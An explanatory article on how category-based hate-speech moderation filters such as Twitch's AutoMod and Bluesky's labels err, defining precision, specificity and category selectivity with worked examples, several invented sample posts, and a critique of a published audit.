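# Precision and specificity of content moderation filters for race, religion, misogyny and other protected categories

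## How a category-based moderation filter works and how it errs

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and chat messages an online service will carry, and on what terms. Large services receive more text than people can read, so they pass much of it through software that flags messages likely to break a rule. The software looks for hate speech, among other things. Hate speech attacks people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Some services treat it as a single kind of violation, while others divide it by the characteristic attacked and run a separate filter for each. Here, a filter is any rule or model that flags content as violating one category of a policy. A service's filters can differ widely in how often their flags are right, which matters both to people whose posts are removed and to people whom hateful posts attack.

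### From policy to category

A category-based filter starts with a written policy. Twitch, a live-streaming service where viewers talk in a text chat beside the video, forbids conduct that denigrates, harasses or encourages violence against someone because of a "protected characteristic". Its *Hateful Conduct Education Resource* lists fifteen examples of these characteristics, including race, caste, immigration status, religion, gender identity, disability and veteran status.

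In December 2016, Twitch launched AutoMod, a tool that holds back suspect chat messages. Twitch's *Moderators are the sword now AutoMod is the shield* (2016) lists one category for protected characteristics, "identity", alongside sexual language, aggressive speech and profanity. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s Twitch chat gets nicer with AI-powered moderation* (2016), the identity category covered words "referring to" race, religion, gender, orientation, disability or similar. Taken literally, that includes words people use to discuss religion without attacking anyone.

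AutoMod now has four hate filters with narrower definitions, which Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, reproduce as they stood in July 2024. All four concern "hatred or prejudice":

- Disability: based on perceived or actual mental or physical abilities.
- Sex, sexuality and gender: based on sexual identity, sexual orientation, gender identity or gender expression.
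- Misogyny: against women, including sexual objectification.
- Race, ethnicity and religion: based on any of those three.

The category boundaries are odd in places. The misogyny definition protects only women, while the other definitions protect anyone attacked over the characteristic, including members of majorities. An insult to lesbians could fit two filters at once. Racial and religious hatred, which many people would separate, share a filter. None of the definitions names age, caste, immigration status or veteran status, although caste could arguably count as ethnicity. Some errors therefore arise when the policy is translated into categories, before any software runs. For example, a post attacking veterans breaks Twitch's policy, but no hate filter is designed to catch it.

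Bluesky, a social network of short public posts, has only one label, "intolerant", for discrimination against protected groups. Bluesky (2026) reported about 60,200 uses of it in 2025 and listed all of them as manual. The label is therefore applied by moderators rather than a filter, but people can make the same kinds of mistake, and researchers can count them in the same way. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, sorted the posts carrying each label into clusters of similar content. Under "intolerant" they found transphobia, anti-gay slurs, Islamophobia, anti-Christian abuse and racial abuse, as well as several clusters that mock Donald Trump and other political targets with a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Politics is not on Twitch's list of characteristics, so of AutoMod's four filters only the disability filter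 could plausibly cover those posts, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it should.

Many commercial services that supply moderation software to other companies also have a single hate category. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for one such free service, defines hate by race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste, and adds a second category for hate that includes violence or serious harm. Hatred of an unprotected group, such as chess players, counts as harassment instead.

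### From score to decision

Many filters return scores instead of a yes or no. For each category, OpenAI's model returns a number between 0 and 1 that represents its confidence that the text belongs there. The number does not measure severity, so a mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a vicious one in veiled language. The filter flags items that score above a chosen threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services, reports that a site usually sends a text to the service and gets scores back, and the site's staff then decide what score counts as a violation and what happens next.

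Bluesky labels images automatically. It sends every uploaded picture to an outside company, Hive, whose models score it on about a hundred visual concepts, and fixed rules turn those scores into labels. Under the rules Bluesky published in 2024, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label, so a picture that scores 0.95 is treated the same as one that scores 0.05. Singh and colleagues examined 36 harmful posts that this system had missed. In 22 of them, the picture scored at least 0.55 on a concept that the rules use, but below the threshold for that concept. In the other 14, the high scores were all on concepts for which Bluesky had no rule. Lower thresholds would catch some of the 22 but none of the 14, and would cause more false alarms. Although this evidence comes from images, a filter for hateful text that applies fixed rules to scores can fail in both ways.

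Twitch streamers set a level for each filter, from 0 (off) to 4 (strongest), rather than working with scores. They can also choose a preset; the level 2 preset sets all four hate filters to 2, bullying to 1 and swearing to 0. If a message trips any active filter, AutoMod labels it with a category and holds it until a moderator allows or denies it. The category names that Shukla and colleagues received from Twitch's programming interface were "ableism", "homophobia", "misogyny" and "racism". These do not match the public names, so the researchers had to infer which belonged to which. Presumably an anti-Muslim message is labeled as racism.

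Shukla and colleagues noticed that certain messages, most of them containing specific slurs, appeared neither in the chat nor in AutoMod's queue. They suspect that Twitch removes these messages at an earlier stage, apparently by word list, and call this pre-filtering. It makes a filter harder to evaluate, because some of the easiest cases never reach it.

Hartmann and colleagues mention age barriers, temporary holds, warning labels and exclusion from recommendations as alternatives to deleting a flagged post. A site can also send every flagged post to a human reviewer, or only the posts that score close to the threshold. Jigsaw, the Google company behind the widely used Perspective service, discourages full automation, and OpenAI tells its customers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. OpenAI also warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration because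 it keeps upgrading the underlying model, which can change which posts a fixed threshold flags.

### Five outcomes for one filter

Suppose a streamer turns on only the misogyny filter. Each message then has one of five outcomes, illustrated below with invented posts.

| Outcome | Invented post | What the post is |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | "Women are too stupid to be allowed a vote." | Misogyny |
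| Flag on benign content | "Gran's boss told her women were too stupid for engineering. She ended up running the firm." | A story against misogyny |
| Flag on hateful content of another category | "No decent woman should have to live next door to Muslims." | Religious hatred |
| Miss | "Another girl playing a shooter. Somebody's kitchen must be very quiet tonight." | Misogyny, by insinuation |
| Correct pass | "The women's final starts at eight, who's watching?" | Harmless |

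Benign content is content that violates no category of the policy. The story about Gran is benign, but a filter that relies on word patterns could easily flag it because it contains nearly the same phrase as the post about the vote. The same filter could miss the kitchen joke, because the joke contains no hateful words and a reader has to know the stereotype to see the insult.

The flag on the post about Muslims can only happen in a system with several categories, because a system with a single hate category doesn't have to identify which group is targeted. Most viewers would probably not call the flag an error, since they would be glad to see the message held for any reason. But the streamer asked for a misogyny filter, and the message is not misogynistic, so the filter was wrong about its own category. If the streamer had turned on all four filters, the only harm might be a wrong label,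 and the misogyny filter might even catch a message that the religion filter had missed.

By the same reasoning, if the misogyny filter lets the post about Muslims through, that is a correct pass for this filter, even though a hateful message has reached the chat.

### The basic rates

Counting these outcomes requires reference labels, the human judgments against which researchers score a filter. These labels depend on researchers' choices, such as how to combine annotators' ratings. For one collection of social media posts, Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful in their overall test only if every annotator had found it offensive. When they sorted posts from the same collection by category, an average rating of one half was enough.

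One example illustrates the other basic terms. Singh and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 Bluesky posts from 2025. Two of the researchers judged each post safe or unsafe, and a third settled disagreements. The team found 27 unsafe posts.

- Prevalence is the share of all content that truly violates a category. Here it was 2.7%, with every kind of harm taken together.
- Recall is the share of violating items that the system flags. Bluesky had labeled 6 of the 27, a recall of about 22%. The false negative rate, the share that the system misses, was the other 78%.
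- The false positive rate is the share of non-violating items that the system wrongly flags. Bluesky had labeled none of the 973 safe posts, so the rate in this sample was zero.

The recall figure is rough because it is based on only 27 unsafe posts. For a filter with one category, "non-violating" means everything outside that category, so a misogyny filter's false positives include both the story about Gran and the post about Muslims.

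Researchers rarely test hate filters on ordinary traffic because a thousand random posts contain too few hateful ones to measure how a filter performs on religion or disability separately. Hartmann and colleagues used existing datasets and balanced them so that half the posts were hateful, both overall and for each group.

A single hate category can hide large differences in error rates between groups. ToxiGen, one of the collections Hartmann and colleagues used, consists largely of machine-written statements about minority groups. On a general sample of it, Google's moderation service wrongly flagged 39% of the benign statements. On 200 hateful and 200 benign statements about Jewish people, the service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the benign ones, or more than 92%. Synthetic sentences are an imperfect guide to real posts, but that alone can't explain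 so large a gap. A site that tracks only an overall error rate would see something like the 39%, and with a single hate category it could not relax the threshold for posts about Jewish people without relaxing it for everybody.

Separate filters make some of these differences visible and adjustable, but only between categories. AutoMod's race, ethnicity and religion filter still covers Black, Jewish and Muslim people with a single setting.

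### Whom an error touches

An error can affect the target group, which the post is about or attacks; the author, who wrote the post; and the audience, which is everyone else who reads it or would have read it. Hartmann and colleagues make a similar distinction between the target group, which is less protected when a filter misses hate, and the author, who is silenced when it wrongly flags a message.

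When the kitchen joke gets through, women bear most of the harm, beginning with the streamer, but the rest of the audience has to read it too. When the filter holds the story about Gran, the author loses a message and the audience loses a good story. Women may lose something as well, since the post was on their side. The text doesn't show whether the author is a woman. Authors often belong to the group they write about, most obviously when they use a reclaimed slur, one that members of the insulted group have taken up in a friendly or proud sense. But effects on authors and effects on the group they write about need separate evidence. Shukla and colleagues sent all their test messages from chatbot accounts they had created, so their audit can show how AutoMod treats messages about women, but not how it treats messages written by women.

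The harm an error does depends on what action the flag triggers and when. AutoMod's hold is temporary, but if a moderator takes ten minutes to approve a message in a fast live chat, the conversation has already moved on. Bluesky's "intolerant" label by default puts a warning in front of the post that readers have to click through, so the author loses some readers. Singh and colleagues measured a median delay of 13 days between a post and its "intolerant" label, compared with 5.5 seconds for pornography, so even a correct label usually reaches a hateful post after most of its audience has seen it.

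## Three measures of a specific filter

A "specific" misogyny filter can mean one where most of the messages it flags are misogynistic, one that flags almost none of the other messages, or one that rarely confuses misogyny with other kinds of hate. Each of these measures has its own formula, and a filter can do well on one and poorly on another.

We can compare the formulas using a hypothetical chat of 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are misogynistic, 2,000 are hateful in some other way and 97,000 are benign. A misogyny filter flags 600 of the misogynistic messages, 300 of the other hateful ones and 485 of the benign ones, for a total of 1,385 flags. For simplicity, we assume for now that each hateful message belongs to only one category and that the policy forbids only hate.

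### Precision, strict and loose

Precision is the share of flagged items that truly violate the filter's own category:

precision = flagged items in the category ÷ all flagged items = 600 ÷ 1,385 = 43.3%

Precision is the probability that a message flagged by the filter is misogynistic. In this chat, it is slightly below 50%.

Any-violation precision is more forgiving, because it counts a flag as right if the message breaks any rule:

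any-violation precision = flagged items that violate some rule ÷ all flagged items = 900 ÷ 1,385 = 65.0%

Singh and colleagues used this looser measure on Bluesky. They sampled 1,000 labeled posts, spread about evenly over nine labels, and counted a label as correct whenever their annotators found the post unsafe, even if another label would have fitted better. By that count, the label was correct for 66.7% of the 111 posts labeled "intolerant". On the same annotators' judgments, the label's strict precision can't be higher than that and is probably lower, since a crude insult that attacks no protected group could also count as unsafe. But 79% of those posts were replies, and the annotators read them without the rest of the conversation, so some of the labels they rejected may have been right.

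### The true negative rate

The true negative rate starts from the messages that the filter ought to ignore:

true negative rate = unflagged items outside the category ÷ all items outside the category = 98,215 ÷ 99,000 = 99.2%

Specificity is the probability that the filter leaves a non-misogynistic message alone. In medicine, a test's specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative.

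The 99.2% rate and the 43.3% precision are based on the same 785 wrong flags. The rate sounds much better because it is calculated over 99,000 messages, while precision is calculated over 1,385 flags. The gap between the two figures grows as the category gets rarer.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, defines precision and the false positive rate (one minus the true negative rate) as separate measures, but people sometimes treat them as the same. Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021), in *Do You See What I See?*, write that precision and recall "capture false negative and false positive rates". Recall does give the false negative rate, but working out the false positive rate from precision also requires knowing how many messages the filter should and should not flag.

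In a system with several categories, the true negative rate is a poor measure of whether a filter can tell misogyny from racism. It combines benign messages with hateful messages of other kinds, and the benign ones far outnumber the rest. The invented filter is thirty times as likely to flag another kind of hateful message (15%) as a benign one (0.5%). Even if it flagged all 2,000 of the other hateful messages, its true negative rate would fall only to 97.5%.

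### Category selectivity, and what the Twitch audit calls it

Category selectivity leaves out the benign messages:

category selectivity = flagged items in the category ÷ all flagged hateful items = 600 ÷ 900 = 66.7%

The question here is how often the filter has the right kind of hate, given that it has flagged something hateful. In the invented chat, precision is simply any-violation precision multiplied by category selectivity: 65.0% of 66.7% is 43.3%. Low precision can therefore come from flagging harmless messages, from flagging the wrong kind of hate, or from both, and the two factors separate these causes. (On a service that also forbids bullying or spam, the multiplication is no longer exact, because some flagged messages break a rule without being hateful.)

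In their Twitch audit, Shukla and colleagues call category selectivity "filter precision" and describe it as "the specificity of a filter". They report the true negative rate separately, as "TNR". A statistician who read that AutoMod's race, ethnicity and religion filter was the most specific of the four could easily take this to mean that it flags the fewest innocent messages, which category selectivity can't show.

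To write their formula in full, let n(i, j) be the number of posts of hateful category j that filter i flags. With AutoMod's four hate categories, the formula is:

filter precision of filter i = n(i, i) ÷ [n(i, 1) + n(i, 2) + n(i, 3) + n(i, 4)]

The denominator excludes harmless messages. A misogyny filter that flagged 600 misogynistic messages, 20,000 harmless ones and no other hateful messages would therefore score 100%, even though its precision would be under 3%.

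One reasonable argument for leaving benign posts out is that researchers choose more or less arbitrarily how many to include in a test set. That choice changes precision but not category selectivity, which still depends on the mix of hateful posts. The reason Shukla and colleagues give is less convincing. They object to filters that reach beyond their own category because educational or empowering messages often share phrases with hate speech. But those messages are benign, so they aren't counted in the formula, and the researchers had to run a separate test to find out how AutoMod treats them.

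### Three awkward filters

Shukla and colleagues introduce their measure with the example of a naive filter that flags every hateful text. This filter has perfect recall, but it doesn't distinguish the category it is supposed to enforce from other kinds of hate. The table below applies it to the invented chat, along with a filter that flags a single misogynistic slur and another that flags everything. Suppose the slur appears in 50 misogynistic messages and in 30 benign ones, where women have reclaimed it and use it among friends.

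| Misogyny filter | Flags: misogynistic / other hate / benign | Precision | Any-violation precision | Category selectivity | True negative rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 600 / 300 / 485 | 43.3% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 99.2% | 60% |
| Flags all hate | 1,000 / 2,000 / 0 | 33.3% | 100% | 33.3% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Flags one slur | 50 / 0 / 30 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 100% | 99.97% | 5% |
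| Flags everything | 1,000 / 2,000 / 97,000 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 33.3% | 0% | 100% |

The filter that flags all hate would be a good general hate filter but a poor misogyny filter. Its any-violation precision is 100%, but its category selectivity is only 33.3%. The filter that flags everything has the same category selectivity, because misogyny makes up a third of the hate in this chat. A filter that picked messages at random would also score about 33.3%, so that is the baseline, and the original filter's 66.7% is twice as good as chance. If a category made up a tenth of the hate, the baseline would be 10%, and a score of 66.7% would be more impressive.

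The one-slur filter scores higher than the original on precision, category selectivity and the true negative rate, yet it misses 95% of the misogyny. None of these measures counts missed misogyny, so they mean little without recall. The filter's category selectivity is perfect even though it wrongly flags 30 messages by women, more than a third of its flags.

### Posts in two categories

Under Twitch's definitions, a post that insults Black women as Black women is both misogynistic and racist, so the misogyny and racism filters can both be right to flag it. This overlap doesn't affect strict precision, which depends only on whether the post belongs to the filter's own category. It causes problems when researchers allow each post only one category, or when a formula adds the categories together.

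Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 misogynistic messages in the invented chat are also racist, and that the misogyny filter flags 100 of those 150. Its category selectivity now depends on bookkeeping:

- If the 150 messages belong to both categories and each flagged message counts once, the score is still 600 ÷ 900, or 66.7%.
- If they belong to both categories and the researchers apply the audit's formula literally, the 100 flagged messages appear twice in the denominator, once under misogyny and once under race. The score falls to 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60.0%.
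- If the researchers file them under race alone, the filter loses credit for 100 correct flags and scores 500 ÷ 900, or 55.6%.

Under the second method, even a perfect filter that flagged all 1,000 misogynistic messages and nothing else would score 1,000 ÷ 1,150, or 87.0%.

Shukla and colleagues faced this problem with real datasets. DynaHate contains about 41,000 hateful and harmless texts that trained annotators wrote to fool hate classifiers. The researchers filed its attacks on Black women under both misogyny and race, but its attacks on Muslim or Asian women under misogyny alone. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a dataset of social media posts, they instead filed attacks on Muslim and Asian women under race, ethnicity and religion. A misogyny filter that flags an attack on Muslim women is therefore scored as correct on the first dataset and incorrect on the second. The difference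 seems accidental, since Twitch's definitions give no reason for it.

Double counting also affects some filters more than others. In the researchers' version of DynaHate, the misogyny category shares posts about Black women with the race category and posts about lesbians with the sexuality category, while the disability category shares none. The misogyny category has 2,677 posts and the race category has 8,200, so each post they share lowers the misogyny filter's best possible score about three times as much as the race filter's. This is a reason to be cautious about the audit's ranking, which put the misogyny filter last. A fairer formula would count each flagged post once and treat the flag as correct if any of the post's categories matches the filter.

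### Which measure matters to whom

A streamer who turns on only the misogyny filter gets a queue of 1,385 held messages, and precision is the share of them that are misogynistic. If the streamer also wants the 300 messages that are hateful in other ways to be held, any-violation precision better measures how much of a moderator's time the filter wastes. The streamer needs recall in either case, because 400 misogynistic messages still reach the chat, and those may be worse than a long queue.

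Category selectivity becomes useful once moderators have let the harmless messages through. The remaining 900 are all labelled as misogyny, but a third of those labels are wrong. A service should care about these errors if it publishes figures on each kind of hate or sets different penalties for different categories, though the streamer may not.

For someone posting a harmless message, the relevant risk is the false positive rate among benign messages, here 0.5%. If the risk were the same for everyone, a person who posts 1,000 harmless messages a year would have about five of them held. According to Shenkman and colleagues, email providers consider a false positive rate above roughly 0.1% too high for a spam filter, and the invented filter's rate is about five times that. Someone deciding whether to appeal a flag wants to know how often flagged messages are harmless. That share is one minus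 any-violation precision, or 35.0%. Strict precision would also count the 300 people who posted other hateful messages as wrongly flagged, though their complaint is much weaker.

A regulator has to consider everyone a filter affects. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy argues that recall captures users' right to a safe experience, while precision shows how far moderation curtails their freedom of expression. This seems right about recall, but precision is a weaker measure of curtailment because it doesn't depend on how much a filter flags. A filter that flagged a fifth as many messages, harmful and harmless alike, would have the same precision as the original, 43.3%, but would hold 97 harmless messages instead of 485. Its false positive rate would be a fifth of the original's. A regulator concerned with free expression should probably ask for both precision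 and the false positive rate.

The law is vaguer than this. As Davy points out, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish only "indicators of accuracy" for their automated moderation. Schedule 4 of the UK's Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to consider a technology's "accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias" before including it in a code of practice. If accuracy means the share of all decisions that are correct, it is close to useless for rare content. Shenkman and colleagues give the example of a model that labels everything "not terrorist propaganda" and is right at least 99.9% of the time. In the invented chat, the misogyny filter is 98.8% accurate, which is lower than the 99.0% for a filter that never flags anything.

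Even a well-chosen measure can mislead a regulator if a service combines its categories into one figure. Singh and colleagues' overall any-violation precision for Bluesky is 83.7%, an average that gives each label about the same weight. Weighting the labels by how many posts carried them in the 2025 data would raise it to about 95%, because pornography is by far the most common label and all 111 sampled pornography labels were correct. The 66.7% precision for "intolerant" would barely affect the weighted average.

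### One table for all the measures

Researchers can avoid choosing among these measures by publishing the counts behind them. The next table gives these counts for the invented chat, with the 2,000 other hateful messages divided among AutoMod's three remaining hate categories. Each row is a filter, and each column is the messages' true category, with the number of messages in its heading. For simplicity, each message again has one category.

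| Filter | Misogyny (1,000) | Race, ethnicity and religion (1,200) | Sex, sexuality and gender (500) | Disability (300) | Benign (97,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | 600 | 100 | 180 | 20 | 485 |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 40 | 720 | 30 | 10 | 400 |
| Sex, sexuality and gender | 90 | 30 | 350 | 10 | 270 |
| Disability | 10 | 20 | 10 | 120 | 340 |

A filter's precision is the cell where its row meets its own category, divided by the row total. Category selectivity is the same cell divided by the row total without the benign column. Any-violation precision is the sum of the row's four hateful cells divided by the full row total. Recall is the filter's own cell divided by the number in that column's heading. The true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate, which is the sum of the row's other cells divided by the number of messages outside the category.

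| Filter | Precision | Any-violation precision | Category selectivity | True negative rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | 43.3% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 99.2% | 60% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 60.0% | 66.7% | 90.0% | 99.5% | 60% |
| Sex, sexuality and gender | 46.7% | 64.0% | 72.9% | 99.6% | 70% |
| Disability | 24.0% | 32.0% | 75.0% | 99.6% | 40% |

The misogyny filter has the lowest category selectivity, but the disability filter has by far the lowest precision, because 340 of the 500 messages it flags are harmless. An audit that published only category selectivity would rank the disability filter second of the four.

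The counts also show where a filter goes wrong, which no single rate does. The misogyny filter flags 36% of the hate about sex, sexuality and gender but only 8% of the hate about race, ethnicity and religion. An engineer would probably look first for insults that people use against both women and gay men.

Posts that belong to two categories need their own columns, such as "misogyny and race". Four hate categories allow fifteen combinations, though most of those columns would be nearly empty. Researchers also need to record every filter's decision on every message. If a service reports only one category for a message that triggers two filters, the table will count the unreported filter as having missed the message.

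A message can trip several filters, so adding up a column doesn't give the number of messages the whole system catches. The four filters raise 740 flags on the 1,000 misogynistic messages, so with all four turned on, the system catches between 600 and 740 of those messages.

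## The audit of Twitch's AutoMod filters

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Shukla and colleagues sent about 107,000 comments through Twitch's AutoMod and recorded which ones it held and why. They concluded that the race, ethnicity and religion filter was the most specific of the four hate filters and the misogyny filter the least. The race filter's lead doesn't mean much, because their measure favors filters for large categories, and the test had about five times as many hateful messages about race and religion as about misogyny. The misogyny filter's last-place ranking is harder to dismiss.

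More than 80% of Twitch channels use AutoMod, according to Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven*, so its mistakes affect many conversations.

### Private streams and three bots

The researchers searched the 43 largest platforms that host users' content for one that supplied its own machine-learning filters and where nobody outside the team would see the hateful messages. They chose Twitch because an untagged stream is effectively private, and because AutoMod has separate settings for each kind of hate and gives a reason for each message it holds.

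The researchers ran their streams with three bots. One posted the messages, slowly enough to stay under Twitch's limit of 20 per 30 seconds. Another joined the chat as a viewer and recorded every message that appeared. The third subscribed to the streamer's feed of messages held by AutoMod, which includes the words that triggered each hold and a category label such as "misogyny". The researchers could therefore identify which filter had flagged a message even with all four turned on. Twitch kept banning the bots, probably because its anti-fraud systems classified them as spammers, and the team used 30 accounts in all. They sent about 300,000 messages, including repeats under different settings, which amounts to roughly eight days of continuous posting at their usual pace.

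The researchers turned on only the four hate filters. They set these to level 4, the maximum, except when comparing levels. Twitch's developer documentation lists four more settings, for aggression, bullying, swearing and sex-based terms. A streamer who used those too would presumably catch some of the hate that the researchers counted as missed.

The comments came from four public collections:

- 20,000 social media posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC).
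- DynaHate's 41,000 or so deliberately tricky texts.
- 40,000 machine-written statements from ToxiGen, half of them hateful.
- About 6,000 tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus, which express hate indirectly, and a similar number of benign ones.

The researchers selected the ToxiGen statements automatically, counting a statement as hateful if it came from a hateful prompt and a classifier gave it a toxicity score of at least 0.8. The hateful half therefore leaves out statements that were harder for that classifier to detect.

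### How often AutoMod was right

In the overall test, a flag from any of the four filters counted as correct if the message was hateful, so this table shows any-violation precision.

| Dataset | Hateful share of messages | Recall | True negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | about 25% | 19% | 91% | 42% |
| DynaHate | 54% | 41% | 59% | 54% |
| ToxiGen | 50% | 7% | 98% | 86% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | about 50% | 6% | 97% | 70% |
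| All four | about 48% | 22% | 84% | 56% |

AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages, and 56% of its flags were correct. Random flagging would have a precision equal to the share of messages that were hateful, so 56% is only slightly better than chance. AutoMod did no better than chance on DynaHate, where it flagged 41% of both the hateful and the benign texts. DynaHate is a harsh test, but about four-fifths of all the flags fell on its texts, so it dominates the overall precision. On the other three collections, precision was well above chance, though AutoMod flagged few messages.

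The 42% precision figure for SBIC is probably too low. Posts were labeled hateful only when the annotators were unanimous, so a flag on a post that most but not all of them found offensive counts as a mistake. None of these precision figures would apply to a live chat, where far fewer than half the messages are hateful.

Shukla and colleagues gave the same task to seven open language models with between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters, prompting each with Twitch's guidelines. On a balanced sample of 10,000 messages, the models' recall ranged from 72% to 86%, while AutoMod's was 24%. The reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply a precision of roughly 58% for AutoMod and between 66% and 80% for the models. AutoMod's low recall was therefore not a trade-off for higher precision. Live chat requires fast decisions, which might explain AutoMod's performance, but even the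 model with 2 billion parameters did far better.

AutoMod seems to rely heavily on particular words. The researchers used a language model to look for swear words in its errors. They found none in 89.8% of the hateful messages AutoMod missed, but nearly 73% of the benign DynaHate texts it flagged contained profanity.

In a small but more direct test, the researchers took 110 offensive SBIC posts that AutoMod had let through, none of which contained a slur, and replaced each group's name with a slur for that group. Twitch blocked all 110 altered posts. The stereotype in each post stayed the same, so the slur must have made the difference. However, Twitch's pre-filtering may have blocked some of the altered posts before they reached AutoMod.

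The researchers also tested whether AutoMod takes the surrounding conversation into account. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful posts sent on their own, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 benign posts. They conclude that AutoMod evaluates each post separately. That is probably true, but the test is weak, because unrelated benign posts wouldn't change what the hateful ones mean.

### Recall by filter

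The researchers then sorted the hateful messages by category and tested each category with only its own filter turned on. They left out the Implicit Hate Corpus, which had too few examples in each category.

| Filter | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22.4% | 44.2% | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| Misogyny | 27.3% | 25.8% | 3.9% | 19.0% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 17.3% | 20.5% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
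| Sex, sexuality and gender | 32.0% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 17.5% |

Shukla and colleagues write that AutoMod flagged hate about race, ethnicity and religion least, at 12.3%, although their table shows a lower rate for disability, 10.6%. These overall rates are misleading because they depend on which datasets each category's messages came from. ToxiGen supplied 78% of the disability messages but 29% of the misogynistic ones, and every filter did badly on ToxiGen. Weighting the three datasets equally gives the disability filter the highest average recall, 23%, and the race filter the lowest, 15%. The researchers' statement therefore arguably describes the filters better than their table does, although the race filter did better than the others on ToxiGen.

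Some of the race filter's misses may be content that its definition doesn't cover. The researchers' race category for DynaHate includes attacks on refugees and asylum seekers, but the filter's definition doesn't mention immigration status.

The labels also need careful reading in the researchers' test of individual target groups, which they ran with all four filters on. They found that AutoMod was better at blocking hate against men, Black people and people with mental disabilities than hate against the other groups. But the 353 DynaHate messages that they counted as hate against men were attacks on gay, Asian and Black men. A high score on those messages reflects how AutoMod handles homophobia and racism more than how it handles hatred of men in general. The result for mental disability is also uneven, since on some datasets 98% of that hate got through.

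### Messages that never reached a filter

The researchers discovered pre-filtering when they compared their logs with the original data and found messages missing. They posted some of the missing messages by hand, and Twitch blocked them again. Twitch's diagram of its moderation shows a service-wide layer above the channel layer where AutoMod works, and the researchers suspect that this higher layer blocked the messages. Even with every AutoMod filter turned off (set to 0), Twitch blocked 0.18% of the hateful tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus.

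Shukla and colleagues put the share of messages removed by pre-filtering at 54.8% for sex, sexuality and gender, 22.0% for race, ethnicity and religion, 6.1% for disability and 1.5% for misogyny. These are probably shares of the messages that Twitch blocked, though the paper describes them as shares of all the messages in each category. Its recall figures count pre-filtered messages as blocked, and total recall for sex, sexuality and gender was only 17.5%, so pre-filtering can't have removed 54.8% of the messages in that category.

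On that reading, pre-filtering removed about 10% of the sexuality messages, 3% of the race messages and well under 1% of the other two categories. The misogyny filter then flagged an estimated 19% of the messages that reached it, and the other three filters each flagged about 9% or 10% of theirs. The sexuality filter's recall looked close to the misogyny filter's, but more than half of it came from a word list.

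A word list protects groups unequally, depending on which slurs are on it. Two forms of the n-word appeared nearly 800 times in the pre-filtered messages. The researchers turned off the race filter and found that pre-filtering accounted for 37.4% of AutoMod's recall on anti-Black hate in SBIC and DynaHate, compared with 8.6% for anti-Muslim hate and 6.1% for anti-Jewish hate.

### Testing the specificity ranking

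To compare the filters' specificity, the researchers turned on all four and sent the hateful messages from every category through them. They used AutoMod's labels to see which filter flagged each message, then calculated each filter's category selectivity, the share of its flagged hateful messages that belong to its own category. The race filter scored highest and the misogyny filter lowest.

The score is flawed because it depends on how many messages each category contains. If the race filter flagged DynaHate's hateful messages at random, it would score about 59%, because about 59% of those messages are in the race category. The misogyny filter would score 19% if it flagged at random.

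Suppose instead that each filter flags 20% of its own category and 5% of every other category. The race filter then flags 1,640 of DynaHate's 8,200 race messages and 284 other messages, for a score of 85%. The misogyny filter flags 535 of the 2,677 misogynistic messages and 560 other messages, for a score of 49%. The two filters are equally good at telling their own category from the rest, but their scores differ by 36 points.

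The next table extends this example to all four filters, first on DynaHate and then on the three datasets combined.

| Filter | DynaHate messages | Score if random | Score at 20% and 5% | Messages in all three | Score if random | Score at 20% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 8,200 | 59% | 85% | 24,740 | 66% | 88% |
| Misogyny | 2,677 | 19% | 49% | 5,045 | 13% | 38% |
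| Sex, sexuality and gender | 2,444 | 18% | 46% | 4,229 | 11% | 34% |
| Disability | 561 | 4% | 14% | 3,594 | 10% | 30% |

On the combined data, a race filter that flagged at random would score 66%, well above the score of a misogyny filter that was four times as likely to flag misogyny as any other kind of hate. The race filter's top score in the audit is therefore almost no evidence that it is selective.

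Giving each category equal weight would remove the problem. Each filter's score would then be its flag rate on its own category divided by the sum of its flag rates on all four. In the example, every filter would score 20 ÷ (20 + 5 + 5 + 5), or 57%.

However, category size doesn't explain why the misogyny filter came last. If the four filters were equally selective, it would come second on the combined data and the disability filter would come last. Its last place is more surprising given the recall figures. After pre-filtering, it caught about 940 messages from its own category, compared with about 360 for the disability filter and 330 for the sexuality filter. To score lower than both, it must have flagged more than two and a half times as many messages from other categories as either of them did.

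That calculation assumes that the scores combine the three datasets, as the researchers' formula implies, and that the filters flag the same messages whether they run alone or together. Misogyny is the smallest category in ToxiGen, so it could rank last on that dataset alone because of its size. But the filters flagged so little of ToxiGen that the dataset should have limited influence on a combined score.

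The misogyny filter probably does flag more hate from other categories than the disability and sexuality filters do, but it is less clear whether those flags are mistakes. One sample message in the paper calls a classmate who uses a wheelchair a "bitch". If the dataset lists disability as the message's only target, a flag from the misogyny filter counts as a mistake, although many people would say the filter was right. Sexist insults are common in attacks on all sorts of people, so there could be many such cases.

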